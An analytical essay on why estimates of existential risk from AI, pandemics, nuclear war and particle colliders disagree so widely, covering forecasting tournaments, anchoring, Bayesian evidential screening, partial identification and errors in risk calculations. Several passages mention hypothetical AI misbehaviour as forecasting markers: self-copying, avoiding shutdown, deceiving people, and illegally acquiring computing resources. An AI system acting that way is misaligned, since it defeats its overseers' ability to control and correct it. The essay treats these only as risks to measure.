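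Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because their forecasts were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

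Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. This correlation may be partly reasonable, since a fragile world would be vulnerable to all three. But it also suggests that people bring a general level of pessimism to every question. If so, the separate estimates contain less independent information than they seem to.

The choice of experts probably mattered too. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

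Forecasters with high reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted other people's answers well, tended to be more sceptical about extinction from AI. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put its probability at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. But the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they may have known that group better. Someone can also predict a consensus well when the consensus is wrong.

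### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to comparing two paths. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel about two possible worlds. In one, progress is slow and AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years.

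| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid world, the median estimate for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, so that claim is better supported than either estimate. The risk differs fivefold between these worlds, but slowing down would not necessarily cut it to a fifth, because the worlds may differ in other ways. For example, progress may be rapid because powerful AI was easier to build than people expected, and a deliberate slowdown would not change that.

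Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most, but the questions also differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys.

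Language models' estimates vary far less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of answers from 241 models ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. But the models probably learned from many of the same texts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so counting them as 241 extra experts would mostly count published human opinions again.

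### How the question changes the answer

In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Members of the same group were then asked to complete the phrase "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events such as death by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first numbers that come to mind. Asking for a percentage suggests numbers between 1 and 99, while asking for odds after mentioning lightning deaths suggests a very small probability.

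An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large would still be a factor of 750, which is larger than almost any disagreement in the tournament.

A similar problem affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described the automation of all labour or AI able to do most human jobs. Anyone who uses such dates to estimate how long a dangerous period will last could get very different survival probabilities from the same experts.

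titotal also describes a mistake that feels like modesty. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may say that there is a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because a lower number would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Being ignorant of an event is not a reason to give it a 5% chance, since there are countless events that we know little about and that almost certainly won't happen. People in the same community may then copy one another's numbers, which makes a guess look like a consensus.

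### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Forecasters' accuracy so far gives little basis for choosing between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but a median cannot remove an error that most forecasters share.

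Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But the experts were further off on the 2024 price of green hydrogen. They expected $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it was $7.50.

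The AI results are some reason to trust the superforecasters less on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would kill everyone. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human labour cheaply, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without it. The experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. The experts' figure was therefore still six times higher with the question of timing largely removed.

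Forecasters learn to assign accurate probabilities by making many predictions and checking the results. If events they call 10% likely happen 30% of the time, they can adjust. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it, and survival is only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%, another puts it at 6%, and we trust them equally. If humanity survives until 2100, our trust in the first should rise only from 50% to 51.3%.

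Short-term and long-term forecasting may also require different skills. Forecasters can often do well on a two-year question by assuming that little will change, but a century-long question about a new technology requires a view of what could change and whether people would respond in time. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which may show whether skill carries over from two years to eight, though applying that result to 80-year forecasts would still require a large extrapolation.

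### Simulating disagreement

An analyst can keep the whole range of estimates for each stage of a catastrophe instead of choosing one number. Bates does this for AI with a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord developed to study why we see no alien civilizations. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probabilities of six stages, from people having strong incentives to build advanced AI to that AI causing an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

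Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six stages, and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. His 1.6% estimate is the geometric mean of the results, a kind of average that gives more weight to very low values.

As in the earlier example with two stages, one small number is enough to make the risk low, and a high number elsewhere does little to offset it. Six stages at 60% each give a risk of 4.7%. Lowering one stage to 10% cuts the risk to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back to only 1.3%. Adding stages makes it more likely that at least one number drawn will be low.

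This is a real property of multiplication, but the respondents' answers reflect disagreement between people, each of whom may be quite confident. They don't measure how the world might be. Mixing the answers can also produce worlds that none of the respondents believes in. Suppose one respondent out of 42 gives every stage a 1% chance, and nobody else gives a very low answer. If the computer took all the answers for each world from a single respondent, 2.4% of the worlds would have a risk below 1%. Because it picks the answer for each stage separately, 13.5% of them do. People who are pessimistic about one stage may well be pessimistic about the next, as the tournament participants were across hazards, and picking separately removes that pattern.

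How to average the answers depends on why people disagree. Suppose one adviser puts a risk at 0.1% and another at 10%. If each is equally likely to have the right theory of how the catastrophe would happen, our credence should be the ordinary average, about 5%. If instead they are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, a geometric average of about 1% may be better. We can't tell which case applies from the survey answers alone, because they are the same in both. Bates considers the choice of average less important than the full distribution, which is reasonable if the aim is to decide what to research. But someone choosing between two paths now needs a credence for each, and in this example the choice of average changes it by a factor of five.

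### Which sources suit which hazards

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They judged the methods behind these estimates by their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use them, and how useful the results would be. No method was best on all four. They also found that researchers often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist. For example, many cite a figure for giant volcanic eruptions that volcanologists tend to consider pessimistic.

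Estimates based on real data can still disagree. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that research making influenza viruses more dangerous would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Extrapolating from smaller disasters means assuming that a pattern holds far beyond the data. titotal extends the pattern of deaths in over 13,000 terrorist attacks until it covers all of humanity, and gets a three in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. But the attacks in the data span only about three factors of ten in size, and the trend has to continue for another seven. If it curved down slightly, the answer could be 1,000 times lower. The steepness of the trend also changed over the period the data cover.

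In a reply to the review, the risk analyst Seth Baum separates the chance of an event from the chance that it would be severe enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but there is no comparable record of how well a modern civilization copes afterwards. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

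| Hazard | Most useful source of numbers | What still needs a guess |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes together | The survival record of humans and other species | Whether modern life has made natural hazards more dangerous |
| Asteroids and volcanoes | Astronomical and geological frequencies | Whether people could prevent or survive the largest events |
| Nuclear war | Past crises and near misses, with expert judgement | Whether a war would lead to extinction or permanent collapse |
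| Engineered pandemics | Laboratory accident records, with expert judgement about later stages | What people could make, and whether anyone would release it |
| Advanced AI | Expert forecasts that assume a particular path | Nearly every stage of the catastrophe |

For the last three, Beard and colleagues recommend using structured methods such as Delphi more. As IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains, experts in a Delphi study rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. This reduces the pressure to conform. A study of AI risks used the method in late 2025. Delphi is better than asking whoever is available, but it cannot supply evidence that none of the experts has.

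Baum finds that the easier methods generally give worse results, and adds that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox accept this trade-off but think the field could easily improve both the ease of its methods and the quality of their results. titotal thinks the numbers are more likely to confuse people than to help them. That seems too harsh for natural hazards, where quite different kinds of evidence agree to within about a factor of ten.

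The disagreement between Ord and the superforecasters is harder to dismiss when a decision depends on comparing two of the newer hazards. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is only about five times theirs, although Hadshar states that they agree on the ratios between risks, if not on their size. They also disagree about whether engineered pathogens are a greater risk than nuclear war. Suppose one path would halve the risk from nuclear war and another would halve the risk from engineered pathogens. The second path would prevent 33 times as much risk as the first on Ord's figures, but only about a seventh as much on the superforecasters'.

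## Whether evidence can settle the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe

Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens differ by a factor of 330. In most subjects, evidence would gradually close a gap like that, but the 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives a mathematical argument that it may never close for catastrophes without precedent.

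Its author calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a very large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, although nobody has ever seen this happen. Astronomers agree on the mechanism, so each new observation of an asteroid narrows down its orbit, and people who started with very different guesses end up with nearly the same number. Astronomers can also use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often larger ones happen. This evidence doesn't settle whether civilization would recover from an impact.

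The same approach would not work for AI. As titotal points out, a trend fitted to the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe present systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

### Rival models that predict the same past

The essay illustrates a dispute about mechanisms with two analogies for superintelligent AI. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, replied with a parable in which superintelligent AI is an approaching asteroid. The essay uses these as examples of two frameworks, not as full accounts of what either man believes. If both frameworks fit everything that has happened so far, another year without catastrophe is about equally likely under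 each.

Under Bayes' theorem, we update the odds between two models by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one model divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is close to 1, the odds hardly change. The author calls this "evidential screening".

Suppose a high-risk model gives an 80% chance of doom and a low-risk model gives 2%. One person starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the high-risk model and another with odds of 1 to 9, so their overall probabilities of doom are 72% and 10%. Each year brings evidence that favours the low-risk model by a factor of 1.05. After ten years, the odds have changed by a factor of only 1.63, and the two people's probabilities of doom are 68% and 7%.

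| How strongly each year's evidence favours the low-risk model | First person after ten years | Second person after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 72% | 10% |
| By a factor of 1.05 | 68% | 7% |
| By a factor of 1.5 | 13% | 2% |
| By a factor of 2 | 3% | 2% |

The same evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so their odds always differ by a factor of 81. Their overall probabilities converge only when the evidence is strong enough to overwhelm both starting points. If each year's evidence changed the odds by a factor of 1.05, their probabilities would take about a century to come within five percentage points of each other.

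Most people consider more than two models, but the author argues that including moderate ones may not keep the total steady. A framework determines which hypotheses look simple, and simpler hypotheses get more weight, so changing the framework can move weight from one whole group of models to another. If enough weight moves, the gap between two people's totals approaches the full difference between the groups, which is 78 percentage points in this example. But the author does not measure how far apart real frameworks are.

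The author also says that this does not make every number equally good, because the length of the shortest program that translates between two frameworks limits how far their odds can differ. The limit is very weak, since each extra bit in the program doubles the factor by which the odds can differ. A 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen characters of text, would allow a factor of more than a million trillion trillion.

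### Partial identification

Econometricians call a quantity "point-identified" if unlimited data, together with the assumptions people are willing to make, would fix its exact value, and "partially identified" if they would only confine it to a range. The economist Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that partial identification is a different problem from having a small sample, because collecting more of the same data does not solve it.

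Missing answers in a survey are a simple case. Suppose researchers ask a random sample of people whether they have had an illness, and 80% answer, half of them saying yes. Between 40% and 60% of the sample have then had the illness, depending on how many of those who did not answer have had it. Asking a million more people would not narrow the range if a fifth of them did not answer either. Researchers often get a single figure by assuming that the people who did not answer resemble those who did, but Manski thinks this is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. His "law of decreasing credibility" states that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, even though they may make it more precise.

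If nobody has ever observed a transition, the data alone allow any probability from 0% to 100%. In the example with two models, assuming that one of them is right narrows the range to between 2% and 80%. The starting odds then determine a single probability within that range. If the two people published only their totals, the result would be what Manski calls "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions.

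Modest assumptions can still narrow a range considerably. Manski imagines three doctors whose records place their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie within all three ranges, which means between 50% and 60%. Separate lines of evidence about a catastrophe could combine in the same way, provided they concern the same quantity.

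Partial identification is also a problem in sciences with far more data. Several dozen groups run climate models that share the same basic physics but differ in the details, and the historical record has not shown which model is best. Manski wants policymakers to consider what each credible model predicts instead of averaging the predictions into one forecast. The shared physics limits how much these models can disagree, but people who disagree about AI may have no common theory that does the same.

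### Whether ordinary evidence can separate the models

One reader of the essay imagined aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor, but who saw one the size of the Moon heading towards it. The reader argued that the aliens could predict the result from physics and geology. The author agreed, because nobody disputes the mechanism in that case. The reader also argued that everyday facts about algorithms, politics and economics bear on what AI will do. The reader concluded that an ideal reasoner could settle the question with what we already know, if necessary by simulating a million civilizations as they built superintelligence.

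The author answered that no amount of computing power can replace evidence that distinguishes between the models. The reasoner would still have to know which laws to simulate, and if both models predict the same facts about algorithms and politics, those facts cannot show which model is right.

That is correct, but it assumes that the models predict the same facts. The author admits that one rival framework may predict some of the past more accurately than another. For example, someone who thinks that advanced AI will deceive people by default should expect researchers to find some signs of this in weaker systems.

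Survival can also be strong evidence. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* compares two hypotheses: that a high-risk year has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that it has a 5% chance. Twenty such years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely if the second hypothesis is true. Someone who began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the first should end up with odds of about 1 to 42,000.

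Evidential screening is therefore most plausible for a danger that lies entirely in the future, such as the moment when AI first surpasses humans at everything. The author goes too far in saying that a thousand safe years of AI might leave people's prior beliefs unchanged. Even if each safe year changed the odds by a factor of only 1.05, a thousand such years would change them by a factor of more than a billion trillion.

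New evidence could also make people disagree more. Suppose an AI company's new model discovers a large number of unknown security flaws. One person may conclude that AI is improving faster than people are learning to control it. Another may see a useful warning that will make governments act in time. The author compares the gap between their views, which sometimes narrows and sometimes widens, to a random walk.

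In the earlier example, the two people's odds differ by a factor of 81, or about 6.3 doublings. If each piece of evidence narrows the gap by a tenth of a doubling, they agree after about 63 pieces. If 40% of the evidence widens the gap by the same amount instead, they need about 320 pieces on average, and if 49% does, about 3,200. If more than half of it widens the gap, they may never agree. But this argument requires the two people to disagree about what each model predicts, whereas in the first argument they differed only in their starting odds.

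The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 studying and debating the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average.

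This supports a weaker claim than the author's, since 5% in seven years is still progress, though slow. The Forecasting Research Institute also chose people who disagreed strongly, so others might converge faster. Much of the dispute was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to AI causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. By late this century, it should be much clearer which group was right about timing.

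The author suggests that rivals look for "agreed precursors". These are observable events that both sides think must come before a catastrophe and agree in advance would raise or lower the risk. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources without human help. If the rivals' models predict such events at different rates, even years without one are evidence.

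It is useful for both sides to agree that the catastrophe requires a certain precursor, even if they disagree about what would follow it. If both give the precursor at most a 5% chance of happening by 2040, neither can give the catastrophe more than 5% by then. But the two groups in the institute's study mostly wanted to know different things. The worried group's best questions were about research on aligning AI with human goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

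Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws a similar distinction between "proximate" and "ultimate" estimates. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the hospitalization rate was proximate and the share of infected people who died was ultimate, though researchers could eventually check the latter against deaths. For AI, researchers can measure how often current safety techniques fail, but they need a long series of judgements to turn that into a probability of extinction.

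### The endless remainder of history

The essay's second argument concerns catastrophes defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A loss is permanent if humanity never recovers from it, and no finite stretch of history can establish that. For example, a dictatorship that has lasted 10,000 years might still fall the next year.

Someone who estimates the risk by simulating many futures needs a test that labels each one as lost or not. The test has to give its answer after a finite number of simulated years, so it cannot account for anything later. If it labels a future as lost after 10,000 years, it would also label as lost a future that is identical until then but in which humanity recovers the next year, and that second label would be wrong. Every workable test therefore misclassifies some possible futures.

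The author also argues that the test's definition needs at least one more bit of information each time the error is halved, and that no computation can supply all these bits. The designer must therefore choose between a simple test that gets more futures wrong and a detailed one that depends more on the designer's worldview.

This proves that no test is perfect, but not that a careful test would make large errors. The guaranteed minimum error halves with every extra bit in the definition, so for a definition a few hundred characters long it could be far too small to matter.

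The argument also makes permanent loss depend only on the endless remainder of history. By that standard, a civilization that flourished for a trillion years and then died out would be no better than one that died out tomorrow. Under Bostrom's definition, by contrast, humanity succeeds if it achieves enough before it ends.

Extinction is easier to define. If it is final, a test can confirm it as soon as nobody is left, although no test can confirm that humanity will never die out. Setting a deadline removes that problem. The persuasion tournament defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000, and by the end of 2100 it will be clear whether that has happened. The second argument therefore does not apply to the tournament's extinction forecasts, although the first still does.

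Permanent stagnation and permanent tyranny are harder cases, but a deadline can help there too. Suppose a collapsed civilization has a 10% chance of recovering in each thousand years, and nothing else can destroy it. A test with a deadline of 10,000 years would have a 35% chance of wrongly counting it as lost. With a deadline of 100,000 years, the chance of this error falls to about one in 38,000. The 10% is a guess, but once there is a deadline, the difficulty is ordinary ignorance about how civilizations recover, not a limit on what anyone can compute.

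### Using the estimates in public policy

A government has to justify its decisions to people who may not share its beliefs. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that this rules out basing policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, and they do not object to forecasting the risk as research. But they think only three things could convince a sceptic that an estimate is right, and that all three are missing for AI extinction risk: similar past cases, a reliable theory that predicts the outcome, or a forecaster with a relevant track record.

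Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long track record would not reveal a forecaster's habit of exaggerating small risks. They compare two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. The first always reports it, while the second never gives a figure below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

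This depends heavily on the two answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration can therefore be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, although detecting it would be much harder for risks near one in a million. Their stronger objection is that someone who is good at forecasting rare everyday events may not be good at forecasting human extinction.

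Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restrictions would probably increase it. They also put the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is low, and a government that does nothing still exposes its citizens to whatever risk there is.

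*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor already support forecasts of AI milestones, so this defense does not answer their objection to forecasts of extinction.

A more important objection for comparing paths, raised by another reader, is that a single probability of doom does not show how much a measure would change the risk, which is what a policymaker needs to know. For asteroids, we can estimate the risk if nobody intervened and how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable so that customers will buy them.

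### One number, two numbers or a set of assumptions

Even if these arguments are right, an unprecedented catastrophe may still have a probability. In the example with two models, 72% and 10% are both coherent credences, and either person can act on theirs. But the evidence does not make them agree, so neither can present their figure as what the evidence alone supports.

One alternative is to report a range, and Lohn (2026) recommends a version of this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Our "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because we know of only one star. Its "plausibility" is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have stars too. If we had to give a single probability, we might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides we have seen, but this would hide how much we don't know.

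A 25% probability of doom can likewise reflect very different views. It could come from an expert who thinks the evidence is complete and points to a 25% risk, or from one who has almost no evidence but thinks the little there is weighs three to one against doom. In Lohn's terms, the plausibility of doom is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

But there is no one correct way to combine experts' views. Suppose two independent experts give catastrophe 15% and 20%, and both assign the rest to safety. One standard rule gives catastrophe a combined plausibility of about 4%, while another, which treats the experts' conflict as ignorance, gives 32%. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts who give these figures are still trying to quantify the unknowable. A range across models has a similar weakness, because it depends on which models someone chooses to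 include.

The most useful way to compare paths is to report the probability of doom on each path under each model, along with the weights on the models. Suppose a slower path would cut the chance of doom from 80% to 60% if the high-risk model is right, but raise it from 2% to 3% if the low-risk model is right, because humanity would face other dangers for longer. The slower path is then safer for anyone who gives the high-risk model more than about a 5% chance. The two people in the example first gave it 90% and 10%, and after ten years of mildly reassuring evidence they give it 85% and 6%. They still disagree about the overall risk by about 60 percentage points, but both should choose the slower path.

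## When the risk calculation itself may be wrong

Where scientists agree on a mechanism and have good data, they can calculate risks of one in a billion or less, but the calculation can still contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that when the calculated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake can easily matter more than the calculated risk itself.

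Suppose physicists report that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. This is the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, and P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. The probability we need is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

but the physicists have supplied only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the reported risk. Even if the physicists had called the catastrophe impossible, making P(X|A) zero, the second term would remain.

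With the same two assumptions, the correction has very different effects on different estimates.

| Reported risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | About one in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| One in a million | About two in a million | Twice as high |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | None |
| 10% | 9.99% | Slightly lower |

The correction moves every estimate towards P(X|not A), which is 0.1% here. Ord and colleagues say that a 10% estimate might become 10.001%, which would require P(X|not A) to be slightly above 10%. Either way, the change is tiny only because the argument is so likely to be sound. People who put the risk from AI at 10% usually rely on much shakier reasoning. If their argument had a 50% chance of being flawed, and we had no idea of the risk in that case, the total risk could be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

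### Errors of theory, model and calculation

An argument is sound in this sense if its theory is adequate, its model applies the theory adequately to the case, and its calculations are correct. If calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds,

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

"Adequate" is weaker than "true". Newton's mechanics is good enough for many purposes, but not for calculating the orbitals of electrons.

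Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory behind it was flawed. He used the planet's temperature and the way it conducts heat to calculate an age of 20 to 40 million years, which is too low by a factor of more than 100. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, so he could not have found the error by checking his work more carefully.

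The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in a hard science who understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high. But their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues use data from hospitals, where people do simple sums with lives at stake. Studies typically find errors in about 5% of drug administrations, and 15–40% of those errors concern the dose, so about 1–2% of doses are wrong. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so they suggest an error rate of one in a thousand per simple calculation. The comparison is loose, since a nurse can give the wrong dose without making an arithmetic error. Errors also appear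 in published science. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, misreports this as one in ten articles rather than results.

Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often whole arguments are flawed. One estimate is that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The rate may be lower in physics, but many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

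### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it could destroy the Earth in one of three ways:

- A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet.
- It might set off vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
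- It might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

Physicists usually answer such fears with the cosmic-ray argument. Fast particles from space have collided with one another and with planets and stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach, without any visible disaster. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us. The collider would add about 2 × 10^11 over its lifetime, so they put the risk of vacuum decay below 2 in 10^36.

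Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. A strangelet produced when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it stopped, whereas a collider might produce one almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space, which could also produce slow strangelets. These would drift into the gas that forms stars, and a star containing one might eventually explode like a supernova. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and they assumed that astronomers would have noticed a rate 50% higher. On that basis, each collider collision has less than a 1 in 10^19 chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. With 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, the annual risk is below two in a billion.

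Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each had just a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which they say would easily overshadow the bound of two in a billion. This comparison skips a step, because the 0.3% must first be multiplied by the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The product still exceeds the bound as long as that chance is above about one in 1.5 million, and showing that it is lower would take a separate argument.

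Jaffe and colleagues describe one way the argument could fail. If strangelets decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second, those made in space would decay before reaching a star, while one made in a laboratory might last long enough to do harm. In that case, they say, the bound "evaporates". They thought this far-fetched and relied mainly on theory, which suggests that dangerous strangelets don't exist and that a collider would be a poor way to make them.

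The physicists also misread their own bound. Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But at a risk of two in a billion a year, we should expect one catastrophe in that time, as the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). The chance of at least one is 63%. Kent stressed that a bound is not an estimate and that the true risk may well be zero. But if the bound is our only reassurance, he thinks we should ask whether we would accept a risk that high, which would amount to 120 expected deaths over ten years. In 2015, after a query about his figures, Kent found that his own paper had given one of the bounds it criticized as twice its actual value.

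### The selection effect

Five years after the collider started running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) described a more basic flaw in the cosmic-ray argument, which ignored the anthropic shadow. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilized each region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a region that had so far escaped it.

To get around this, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that would have been different if disasters were common. This is easy for black holes and strangelets, because we could have survived the destruction of Mars or a distant star, and the other planets and many very old stars are intact. Vacuum decay is harder to test because it travels at the speed of light, so we would see it only as it destroyed us. For that, they used the Earth's age. If decay often destroyed regions of space, most observers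 would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of these kinds strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review suggested that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as a collider, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

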